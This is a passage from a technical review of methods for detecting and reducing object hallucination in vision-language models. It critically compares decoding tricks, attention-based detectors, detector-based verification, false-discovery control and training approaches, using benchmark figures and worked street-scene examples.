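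VCD also improved some scores under greedy decoding, but mainly by making the model say "yes" more often. On POPE's random questions about COCO images, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" 39.2% of the time, although half the objects were present. VCD raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. The model tends to answer "no" when it receives a noised image, so subtracting those scores favours "yes". On adversarial questions about GQA images, the model already said "yes" too often. VCD raised the share from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. The added false "yes" answers are hallucinations, which VCD is meant to prevent.

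Yin and colleagues then tried a sham method that changed the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. It reached 89.6% on the random COCO questions, one point higher than VCD.

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with captions and included two newer models. The table shows the percentage of captions with at least one invented object.

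| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the cut-off only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models, and the cut-off alone beat VCD. Replacing VCD's correction for LLaVA-1.5 with random numbers of similar size lowered the figure from 57.2% to 51.4%. Yin and colleagues found that combining VCD with greedy decoding raised the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 21.6% to 25.4%.

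Bendre and colleagues conclude that the contrastive correction contains no information about hallucination. Their evidence is strong for VCD, which raised the scores of 51% of the invented objects in Qwen2.5-VL's captions but only 38% of the real ones. It is weaker for SID, which raised the scores of real objects more often than those of invented ones in all three models (71% versus 61% for Qwen2.5-VL). SID's correction therefore seems to contain some useful information, but too little to beat greedy decoding.

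Newer methods may do better. *CRoPS*, which Bendre and colleagues did not test, reports a 20% improvement in CHAIR. It removes important words from the text as well as visual tokens when it calculates the scores to subtract. Other methods steer the model by changing its internal vectors while it writes. In *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), this lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 47.4% to 43.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.4% to 26.4% for InternVL3, both with greedy decoding. *Revis* (2026) reports a fall from 45% to 43% for Qwen3-VL when captions could be up to 512 tokens long, and a small rise in POPE recall.

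These gains are smaller than the differences between laboratories' results. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-VL invented objects in 22.8% of its captions in one of these papers and 47.4% in another, probably because the prompts or caption lengths differed. On POPE's "popular" COCO questions, VCD improved LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 4.6 points in Ma and colleagues' tests and by 0.4 points in Yin and colleagues' tests, mostly because the model started at 82.7% in the first and 85.8% in the second.

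#### The cost in real objects

A method can also lower the hallucination rate by making the model say less. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six methods on three 7-billion-parameter models and measured recall as well as hallucination. Methods that reduced hallucination usually made the model mention fewer real objects too, while VCD and a similar method, M3ID, increased both hallucination and recall. Only two methods, CAAC and CEI, reduced hallucination in captions without lowering recall. Fazli's group developed both, so an independent test would be useful.

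The researchers also tested the six methods on three models with MMStar, a broader test of visual ability. Of the 18 results for the perception of fine detail, only two improved by more than one percentage point, and most got worse. A developer who uses such a method to stop a model from inventing hydrants should therefore check whether it still recognises distant pedestrians.

### Attention to the model's own words

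A model's attention weights may reveal an invented object without any change to the text. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, propose the Prelim Attention Score, which measures how much attention an object word gives to the words that the model has already written. These earlier words are the "prelim". In one layer with H attention heads, the parts of the network that each calculate their own set of weights, the score for the word at position k is

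PAS = (1 / H) × Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(k, j)

where Aₕ(k, j) is the weight that head h gives to an earlier output word j. If "bus" gives 25% of its attention to the earlier output and "hydrant" gives 45%, their scores are 0.25 and 0.45, and the hydrant is more suspect.

On COCO images, PAS separated invented from real objects with an AUROC of 84.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 85.6% for MiniGPT-4 and 84.5% for Shikra. Another score, based on attention to the image, reached 81.5%, 88.0% and 71.9%. PAS uses weights that the model calculates anyway, so it needs no second pass through the network.

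An AUROC of 84% is too low for deleting flagged objects automatically. A detector with that AUROC might catch 70% of the invented objects but also flag 20% of the real ones. Among 100 mentions, 20 of them invented, it would catch 14 invented objects and wrongly flag 16 real ones.

Part of the PAS score may reflect a word's position. PAS adds up the attention to all earlier output, which grows over the course of a caption, and invented objects are more common late in captions. In the first layer, which PAS uses by default, attention to the marker at the start of the input was almost as good a signal, with an average AUROC of 83.5% compared with 84.8% for PAS. The marker contains no information about the image, but attention to it probably falls as the text grows and could therefore indicate position. HaloProbe showed that position can distort attention comparisons in this way. Comparing PAS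 with a detector that uses only word position would show how much PAS adds.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also tried a more direct test, comparing an object's score for the actual image with its average score for a set of other images. If the scores were similar, the model had probably ignored the image. The test averaged an AUROC of 82.2% over two datasets, against 85.0% for PAS, and it needs 80 extra passes with COCO's 80 classes.

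Los Alamos National Laboratory, where some of the team work, publicised the score in June 2026, when the researchers presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR. In the laboratory's news release, *Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026), one of its computer scientists describes PAS as a real-time monitor that works with major existing models. However, the paper's main results come from three 2023 models describing everyday photographs, and it leaves question answering to future work. Users of a commercial service also cannot calculate the score unless the company provides the attention weights.

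### Attention drift and masking

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, look at how attention moves across the image from one layer to the next. Their method, CADMP, has four steps:

1. For an object word, record the share of image attention that each visual token receives in every layer.
2. Calculate how much this distribution changes between neighbouring layers.
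3. Find the largest change, take the layer just before it and paint the 30% of the image with the most attention grey.
4. Run the model again and see how far the probability of the same word falls.

The change in step 2 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions:

Kᵢ = Σₓ pᵢ(x) × log [pᵢ(x) / pᵢ₋₁(x)]

Here pᵢ(x) is the share of attention on visual token x in layer i. If an image had only two tokens and their shares changed from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, K would be 1.76. If the shares stayed the same, K would be 0. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attention changed more on average for invented objects than for real ones, especially between layers 8 and 16.

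A small network, which the researchers trained on labelled examples, combines these changes with the word's probability before and after masking. For objects in captions of COCO images, it outperformed the best earlier method in their comparison:

| Model | CADMP, AUROC (%) | Best earlier method, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 87.4 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.6 | 74.2 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | 87.1 | 82.5 |

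Accuracy improved much less. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was 87.6% with CADMP and between 86.6% and 86.9% with the six earlier methods. The earlier methods probably scored so close together because about 87% of the mentioned objects were real and these detectors accepted almost all of them.

The masking step tests whether a word depends on part of the image, not whether the word is right. If the model has mistaken a red bollard for a hydrant, covering the bollard should lower the probability of "hydrant", and the invented object will look well supported. The masking experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues showed that such misreadings are common. A mask that covers 30% of a street photograph also hides much more than a distant cyclist, so the probability of "cyclist" may fall because the road is hidden.

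### Comparing several captions

A user without access to a model's scores or attention weights can still compare several captions of the same image, as in BetterCheck's self-check, and delete any sentence that the other captions do not support.

The table applies a simple version of this check to three captions. It assumes that the captions are independent and uses invented probabilities.

| Object | In one caption | In at least two of three | In at least one of three |
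|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 95% | 99% | over 99% |
| Traffic light, often omitted | 40% | 35% | 78% |
| Hydrant, invented occasionally | 10% | 3% | 27% |
| Parking meter, invented habitually | 90% | 97% | over 99% |
| Cyclist, missed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Keeping only objects that appear in at least two of the three captions removes most of the occasional hydrants and makes the traffic light slightly less likely to appear than in a single caption. Merging all three captions recovers the traffic light much more often, but it also includes more hydrants.

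Neither rule removes the parking meter, because the model repeats that error. The 2023 models that Zheng and colleagues tested often repeated their errors too. Correct sentences can also fail the check. In BetterCheck, GPT-4o's self-check discarded far more correct sentences than wrong ones.

None of the rules recovers the missed cyclist. In the original junction description, deleting the invented hydrant raises precision to 100%, but recall remains 70%. A correction can add missed objects only if a model processes the image again or a detector proposes new objects.

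### Verifying each object by location

A separate vision model may catch errors that a VLM repeats. Woodpecker, an early system of this kind, corrected finished answers without retraining the VLM. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Software extracts the objects, attributes and relations from a text, a detector or another VLM looks for them in the image, and the software deletes or rewrites whatever it cannot confirm. The checking model can make mistakes too, and a detector's score for an object may change with the wording of the query.

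Ren and colleagues therefore send four queries for each object to a detector that accepts free text. For a hydrant, these are "hydrant", "a photo of hydrant", "an image containing hydrant" and "hydrant in the scene". Their method, SSAV, combines the detector's scores with a measure of whether it finds the object in the same place for all four queries. This measure is high when the top-scoring boxes overlap and when, for each query, one box scores clearly above the rest.

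A geometric mean combines the two kinds of evidence. If the queries score 0.9 on average but their boxes are so scattered that the location measure is 0.1, the result is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. An ordinary average would give 0.5. A strong response to the word "hydrant" therefore cannot fully make up for boxes in four different places.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, SSAV reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 49.4% to 32.8%, and the share of object mentions that were invented from 13.8% to 8.2%. These reductions are much larger than those from the decoding methods Bendre and colleagues tested on the same model. On yes/no questions, SSAV adjusts the balance between the two answers instead of deleting text, and accuracy rose by 1.8 points on the popular questions and 3.2 on the adversarial ones. All three models in the study, LLaVA-1.5-7B, mPLUG-Owl2 and MiniGPT-4, are old, and a recent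 model that invents fewer objects has less to gain.

CHAIR does not penalize such a filter for deleting a real object, so these figures do not show how many pedestrians it would remove from a street description. If the detector finds no convincing box for a distant person, the filter could delete that person from a correct sentence. Agreement between the four queries is not independent confirmation, because one detector answers all of them from the same image and may mistake the same red bollard for a hydrant all four times.

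Confirming that an object exists also leaves much of a sentence unchecked. "Eight pedestrians" passes if the detector finds one pedestrian, and "a red bus" passes if it finds a white one. SSAV checks only objects in a fixed vocabulary, so a developer would have to add kerb ramps before it could verify them.

### CORAL: limiting the share of false objects

The methods above reduce hallucination by an unknown amount. Liu, Tian and Xie (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, present CORAL, which is meant to keep the average share of false objects below a limit that the developer chooses. Statisticians call this share the false discovery rate (FDR). Its counterpart, power, is the average share of real objects that survive:

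FDR = average over images of (invented objects kept / all objects kept)

Power = average over images of (real objects kept / all real objects)

For a single image, the false share is 1 minus precision, and power is recall. A 10% limit applies only to the average across images, so nine images without errors and one in which every object is invented would meet it.

#### How the threshold works

CORAL adds random noise to the image's visual vectors to make one altered version, and subtracts the same noise to make another. For each object, D₊ and D₋ are the amounts by which its score falls in the two versions. The mirror statistic combines them:

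M = |D₊ + D₋| − |D₊ − D₋|

| Object | D₊ | D₋ | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Hydrant | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Parking meter | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

M is positive when both versions change the score in the same direction and negative when they change it in opposite directions. CORAL assumes that, for invented objects, positive and negative values of the same size are equally likely. The number of strongly negative values then indicates how many invented objects have strongly positive ones:

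estimated FDR at threshold s = number of objects with M ≤ −s / number of objects with M ≥ s

If 20 objects have an M of at least 1 and 2 have an M of −1 or less, the estimate is 10%. CORAL uses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimate within the limit and rejects every object with an M below it.

#### What the guarantee assumes

Liu and colleagues call the symmetry a working assumption and note that random noise does not guarantee it. They checked it with LLaVA-1.5 on 1,500 questions about absent objects and found almost perfect symmetry. But those objects came from POPE's random set, so many were implausible, such as a toaster in a street. The result could be different for absent objects that are likely in the scene, such as a hydrant.

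The parking meter in the table shows how the assumption could fail. Its score rises in both altered versions, which contrastive decoding would treat as a sign of hallucination, but M is positive and CORAL may keep it. The paper acknowledges that the rule does not distinguish this case from real visual support. The guarantee also requires that errors not be too closely linked, but a row of parked cars might make several invented objects more likely at once.

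CORAL also has difficulty with images that contain few objects. Suppose a description names six real objects with M between 0 and 2, and one invented object with M = −2. At any threshold up to 2, the estimated FDR is at least one in six, which is above the 10% limit. The threshold therefore has to rise above 2, and CORAL rejects all six real objects along with the invented one.

For free-form descriptions, Liu and colleagues state the guarantee for tokens, not for whole objects. A name such as "fire hydrant" can take several tokens, and extending the guarantee to objects requires further assumptions.

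#### What the results show

The researchers set the limit at 10% and tested LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on POPE's questions. The table shows the averages over the three models.

| Absent objects | Method | FDR (%) | Power (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Plain decoding | 9.4 | 75.4 |
| Random | CORAL | 7.4 | 91.0 |
| Adversarial | Plain decoding | 9.7 | 52.8 |
| Adversarial | CORAL | 7.6 | 86.5 |

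Plain decoding was already below the limit, so the experiment does not show that CORAL can bring a model under it. CORAL still lost 9% of the real objects in the random set and 13.5% in the adversarial set. With a much stricter limit, accuracy fell because CORAL rejected more real objects.

The rise in power is harder to explain. Rejecting objects cannot increase the number of real ones that remain, so something else must have changed the models' answers. The reason may be that some of the paper's prompts give the model a list of detected objects. With plain decoding, the share of real objects that a model recognises falls from 75.4% on the random set to 52.8% on the adversarial set, though it should be similar in both because the sets differ in their absent objects.

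CORAL needs the model's scores for individual tokens, which many commercial services do not provide. It also calculates M only for objects named in the question or the model's own text. If the model left the cyclist out of a free description of the junction, CORAL would not calculate M for the cyclist, and the false discovery rate could still be zero.

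## Reducing errors through training and the choice of visual encoder

Contrastive decoding and checking leave a model's weights unchanged. Training can change which objects a model names in the first place, and a different visual encoder can change the information the language model receives. Both approaches can reduce hallucination, but training that rewards only accuracy also makes a model leave out more real objects.

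### Preference training

In preference training, a model learns from pairs of descriptions of the same image, one faithful and one with an invented object. Many developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Lee credits to a 2023 paper by Rafailov and colleagues. Training tries to reduce a loss, which for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β × [log (π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))])

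Here x is the image and the prompt, y⁺ is the faithful description and y⁻ is the one with invented content. π is the probability under the model in training, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the faithful description gains more probability, relative to the original model, than the one with invented content. With a larger β, a smaller shift brings the loss close to zero, so the model stays closer to the original.

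Take two descriptions of the junction that differ in one object, with invented log-probabilities:

| Description | Original model | After some training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A bus passes five parked cars and a traffic light" | −14 | −13 | +1 |
| "A bus passes five parked cars and a fire hydrant" | −12 | −15 | −3 |

In the original model, the hydrant is 7.4 (e²) times as likely as the traffic light. Before training, both changes are zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. After training, the changes are 1 and −3, so the bracket is 1 − (−3) = 4. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to −log σ(0.4), or 0.51, and the traffic light is 7.4 times as likely as the hydrant.

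The loss would also be 0.51 if the two changes were −1 and −5. The model would then be less likely to write either sentence, and might write one that mentions neither object. Training on this pair also teaches the model nothing about the missed cyclist, whom neither description mentions.

Lee's four models invented less than the original LLaVA-1.5-7B but also named fewer real objects. Each was trained on a different kind of feedback: judgments by open AI models (RLAIF-V), a reward based on CHAIR (CHAIR-DPO), the model's own scores adjusted with CLIP (CSR), or faithful texts paired with versions containing inserted hallucinations (HA-DPO). None had a significantly better F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than the original.

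Early stopping accounted for only part of the improvement. At equal recall, RLAIF-V's CHAIRᵢ was 4.3 to 5.0 percentage points lower on the COCO images. On AMBER, RLAIF-V cut the hallucination rate from 7.5% to 3.0% while coverage fell only from 51.8% to 50.0%, and early stopping reproduced a fifth of that gain.

Lee also tried to restore the lost objects by adding those that only the original model had named with high confidence. On 500 new images, this raised CHAIR-DPO's recall from 64.6% to 79.5%, close to the original model's 80.1%. But the share of named object types that were invented also rose, from 7.6% to 25.0%, nearly the original model's 26.9%. More than half of the added objects were not in the image, so a developer would have to verify them before using this method.

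### Rewards for accuracy and coverage

If reinforcement learning rewards precision, the safest strategy is to name very few objects. The junction description names three of the five kinds of object in the photograph and one that is not there. Cutting it to "There is a bus" would raise precision from 75% to 100% but lower recall from 60% to 20%.

*Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses F1 as the reward. F1 is 67% for the full description and 33% for the sentence about the bus.

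The two rewards also score doubtful objects differently. If a description names n kinds of object, of which c are actually in the image, and the image contains t kinds in total, precision is c / n and F1 is 2c / (n + t).

Suppose the model adds an object that is real with probability p. Expected precision rises only if p is greater than c / n, which is 75% here. Expected F1 rises if p is greater than c / (n + t), which is 33%. If the cyclist is 60% likely to be real, naming it would lower the expected reward under precision but raise it under F1. F1 would also reward naming an object that is only 40% likely to be real, which may be too permissive for some uses.

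Nguyen and colleagues applied this reward to InstructBLIP. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a short sequence of vectors placed before the prompt, along with a small network that estimates future rewards. A penalty for moving too far from the original model's word probabilities helped keep the captions from turning into bare lists of objects.

| Measure on COCO images | Original (%) | Trained (%) |
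|---|---|---|
| CHAIRᵢ | 25.8 | 6.8 |
| Captions with an invented object | 59.1 | 17.8 |
| Coverage | 71.3 | 70.2 |

This is a large reduction in hallucination with almost no loss of coverage, although InstructBLIP is a 2023 model and the result comes from a single training run. The reward also doesn't account for undercounts, because it depends only on the kinds of object, not on how many there are.

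In a comparison on video descriptions, *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested rewards for the accuracy and coverage of individual claims:

| Reward | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 43.1 | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| Recall only | 36.4 | 39.9 | 38.1 |
| Full combined reward | 48.2 | 36.3 | 41.4 |

The full reward beat the precision reward on both measures. But simply combining precision and recall gave an F1 of only about 38.8%, so most of the improvement came from how the researchers calibrated the two parts.

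*ClaimDiff-RL* compares two rewards for training Qwen3-VL-32B to caption still images. When a judge model gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10, hallucinations fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts. The second reward counted individual errors, including omissions, and gave serious ones more weight. It kept the captions longer and balanced hallucinations and omissions better. The researchers also penalised repeated hedging, because a model could otherwise avoid errors with phrases such as "possibly a cyclist". Gemini 3 Pro was the judge both in training and in the main test of hallucinations and omissions, so some of the improvement may reflect how that model scores captions.

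*BalCapRL* (2026) and *CCCaption* (2026) also reward correctness and completeness separately. *BalCapRL* additionally considers whether a person could point to what a statement describes, as they could with a bollard but not with "a lively atmosphere".

### Training perception before reasoning

Developers can also train a model to answer questions about visual details before they train it to reason. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Thinking*, used reinforcement learning in three stages:

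1. Visual perception: questions about details and spatial relations, based on captions of about 15,000 photographs.
2. Textual reasoning: about 13,000 mathematics problems without images.
3. Visual reasoning: problems that require both, such as geometry and questions about documents.

For the first stage, a language model wrote questions and answers from the captions. The researchers kept a question only if the VLM answered it wrongly from the image and correctly from the caption. This filter selects questions that expose failures of perception, but it can also select questions whose captions are wrong. If a caption calls a white bus red, a VLM that correctly answers "white" fails the question, and training rewards it for answering "red".

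The table compares the original Qwen3-VL-8B with a version trained on all the data mixed together and a version trained in stages. RealWorldQA consists of practical questions about everyday scenes, many photographed from vehicles.

| Test | Original (%) | Mixed (%) | Staged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual mathematics, four tests | 45.2 | 49.6 | 51.1 |
| RealWorldQA | 70.9 | 75.6 | 74.5 |
| MMStar | 70.0 | 70.6 | 73.1 |
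| POPE | 88.1 | 87.2 | 87.9 |

Staged training gave the best average in mathematics, and the model's reasoning was 20.8% shorter than after mixed training. On V*, the test with small objects, the staged version scored 83.8% and the mixed version 80.6%, a difference of six questions. But mixed training did better on RealWorldQA. Neither version beat the original model on POPE, so the study gives little evidence that staged training reduces invented objects.

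Wu and colleagues also trained the visual encoder in the staged runs but froze it in the mixed run, so the advantage of staging may come partly from training the encoder. Reversing the order of the stages lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average in visual mathematics from 42.3% to 37.7%, but Qwen3-VL-8B's only from 51.1% to 50.0%. Training the first stage by imitating captions lowered the older model's score by 5.2 points and the newer one's hardly at all. The benefit of a training recipe therefore seems to depend on the starting model. The comparison did not include VAPO, which rewards accurate perception during reasoning.

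### EGM: finding the object that a phrase describes

A model may recognise every cyclist in a photograph and still choose the wrong one when a user asks about "the second cyclist from the left". In *EGM*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to draw a box around the object that a phrase describes. They noted that small and large models in the same family have visual encoders of similar size, and suspected that small models fail because they understand language less well.

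Three commercial models classified the failures of InternVL3-8B on the RefCOCO tests, which include RefCOCOg. GPT-4 attributed 62.8% of the failures to complex prompts, GPT-5 48.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 46.8%, an average of 52.8%. These prompts contained spatial relations, ordinal numbers or similar conditions, and the images contained several similar objects. In one example, the model found a chair but ignored the requirement that it be empty and next to a man.

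The judges attributed at most 1.0% of the failures to small objects, but this figure probably does not apply to distant pedestrians. The judges also disagreed about wrong labels. Gemini attributed 27.6% of the failures to them, and GPT-4 attributed 0.6%.

For training, a commercial model received the correct box and wrote a short explanation of how to find the object. The small models learned to imitate these explanations and then practised through reinforcement learning, with the reward

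reward = 0.5 × IoU + 0.5 × S

where S is 1 if the IoU is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A box with an IoU of 0.6 earns 0.8, while one with an IoU of 0.4 earns only 0.2. Half of the practice examples were ones that the small model failed and a much larger model solved, and the other half were ones that the small model could already solve. Leaving out examples that both models failed also removed some with wrong labels.

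| Model | Before training (%) | After, without written reasoning (%) | After, with written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 83.6 | 88.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 87.2 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.8 | 88.6 | 91.4 |

The trained 8B model scored slightly higher than the 235B version, which reached 90.5%, and answered in 0.74 seconds instead of 4.32. Zhan and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to reasoning. The 8B model's results fit this explanation, but the two smaller models kept most of their gains when they were not allowed to write out any reasoning.

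The trained 8B model solved about half of the cases that the original had failed. Its accuracy would have risen to about 94% if it had also solved every case that the original got right, so it must have failed some of those.

In a separate test, models had to estimate the full extent of partly hidden objects, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. Training raised InternVL3-8B's accuracy from 62.0% to 73.5% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 71.4% to 73.9%. The test used everyday photographs, and the paper includes driving scenes only as selected examples.

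### Fine-tuning on street images

In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Cities?*, Ro, Kim and Yoon (2025) trained three older models on street scenes. They downloaded 50,000 Google Street View images from Boston, New York, Tokyo, Seoul and Singapore, and used specialised software to outline the greenery, sky and buildings, detect objects and estimate depth. They then used fixed rules to turn these results into 286,444 question-and-answer pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote a step-by-step explanation for each answer.

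The table shows results before and after fine-tuning. Lower is better for the two average errors. The other rows give F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Question | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects, average error | 2.36 → 3.03 | 4.33 → 4.05 | 4.10 → 1.70 |
| Share of the view, average error | 0.18 → 0.22 | 0.21 → 0.27 | 0.21 → 0.11 |
| Is the object present? | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.96 → 1.00 | 0.97 → 0.98 |
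| Which object is closest? | 0.24 → 0.12 | 0.22 → 0.10 | 0.11 → 0.67 |
| Questions with a negation | 0.31 → 0.72 | 0.53 → 0.40 | 0.52 → 0.91 |

BLIP-2 improved on most types of question, while the other two models got worse on several. BLIP-2's estimates of greenery, sky and buildings were still off by an average of 11 percentage points, a large error for a street where trees fill 30% of the view.

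Ro and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the models lose earlier abilities, or that the data contained too few simple questions. Some of the losses may instead come from badly formed answers. In one example, the fine-tuned InstructBLIP repeated the question without answering it. The scoring program treated an unreadable count as zero, so a badly formatted answer could be scored as if the model had detected no cars.

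#### Whether label errors and gains carry over

A model trained on other models' output can learn their mistakes. According to the supplement to *How Well Do Vision–Language Models Understand Cities?*, human reviewers checked 500 question-and-answer pairs and found the object detections plausible in 88% of cases. The errors were mostly overcounts, such as eleven cars where the reviewers could see far fewer. Outlines were plausible in 95% of cases and depth in 94%, but the reviewers judged only whether the values looked reasonable, so smaller systematic errors could have gone unnoticed.

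The written explanations may make such errors worse. Gemini had to write as if it were looking at the image and always reach the supplied answer. If the detector wrongly reported eleven cars, the explanation would describe seeing eleven cars, which would train the model to support a false count with invented observations.

The test answers came from the same software, so a model that copied the detector's overcounts would score better than one that counted correctly. Some improvements may also come from learning arbitrary rules. One question was whether a street would look crowded if two more people arrived, and the correct answer was "yes" when the total reached five. A model that has not seen the training data has no reason to use that threshold.

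The study does not show whether the gains transfer to a new city, because it reports no test on a city left out of training. Researchers could train on four of the cities and test on the fifth, using human labels. Without such a test, a planner in a town with different vehicles, vegetation and pavements cannot assume that BLIP-2 would improve as much there.

### Choosing and combining visual encoders

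EGM compared models with similar encoders, so its results cannot show how much a better encoder would help. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) changed the encoder in a LLaVA-1.5 model and measured ten types of error. GPT-4o-mini inserted one error at a time into accurate captions of 2,000 images, producing about 10,000 pairs of accurate and altered captions. A model failed on a pair if it gave the altered caption a higher probability.

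The table shows failure rates in per cent, with made-up street examples. The last column is for VisionWeaver, the researchers' combination of six encoders.

| Error type | Example | CLIP | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | VisionWeaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object category | a hydrant that is not there | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Count | eight pedestrians instead of twelve | 7.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Occlusion | a whole car inferred from a tyre | 5.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
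| Text | "SHOP" instead of "STOP" | 9.4 | 8.4 | 14.3 | 7.3 |
| Shape | a square sign described as round | 4.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Absolute position | a bus on the wrong side of the image | 11.0 | 11.2 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| Relative position | a cyclist in front of a van instead of behind it | 10.3 | 8.4 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Colour | a white bus described as red | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Action | a standing person described as running | 4.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
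| Interaction | two people talking described as shaking hands | 6.8 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

CLIP was the best single encoder at rejecting invented objects but the worst at counting. DINOv2 did well on colour and position but poorly on text. Wang and colleagues attribute the low text error rate of another encoder, Vary, to its training in text recognition, but ConvNeXt had the same rate of 8.4% without that specialisation.

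The benchmark does not measure how often models make these errors in their own descriptions. A language model may also select an accurate caption because it sounds more natural than the altered one. The differences between encoders are therefore more informative than the low error rates.

VisionWeaver uses CLIP's summary of the whole image to weight each of the other five encoders, then adds their weighted features to CLIP's. The researchers compared it with simpler combinations on POPE and on AutoHallusion, a test with images designed to provoke hallucinations. All versions used the same 3-billion-parameter language model.

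| Encoders | POPE precision (%) | POPE recall (%) | AutoHallusion accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 93.4 | 81.1 | 44.3 |
| Four, features added | 93.9 | 84.6 | 47.6 |
| Six, features added | 94.9 | 82.4 | 47.6 |
| Six, features joined end to end | 94.8 | 81.9 | 42.6 |
| VisionWeaver | 95.1 | 83.3 | 48.2 |

Combining encoders reduced both invented and missed objects on POPE, but adding the features of four encoders worked almost as well as VisionWeaver overall and gave higher recall. VisionWeaver's weights depend on the image and not on the question, so for a given image it combines the encoders the same way whether a user asks about a shop sign or a cyclist.

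All the encoders received images of only 336 × 336 pixels, as in LLaVA-1.5, so combining them could not recover a distant cyclist that was lost when the photograph was shrunk.
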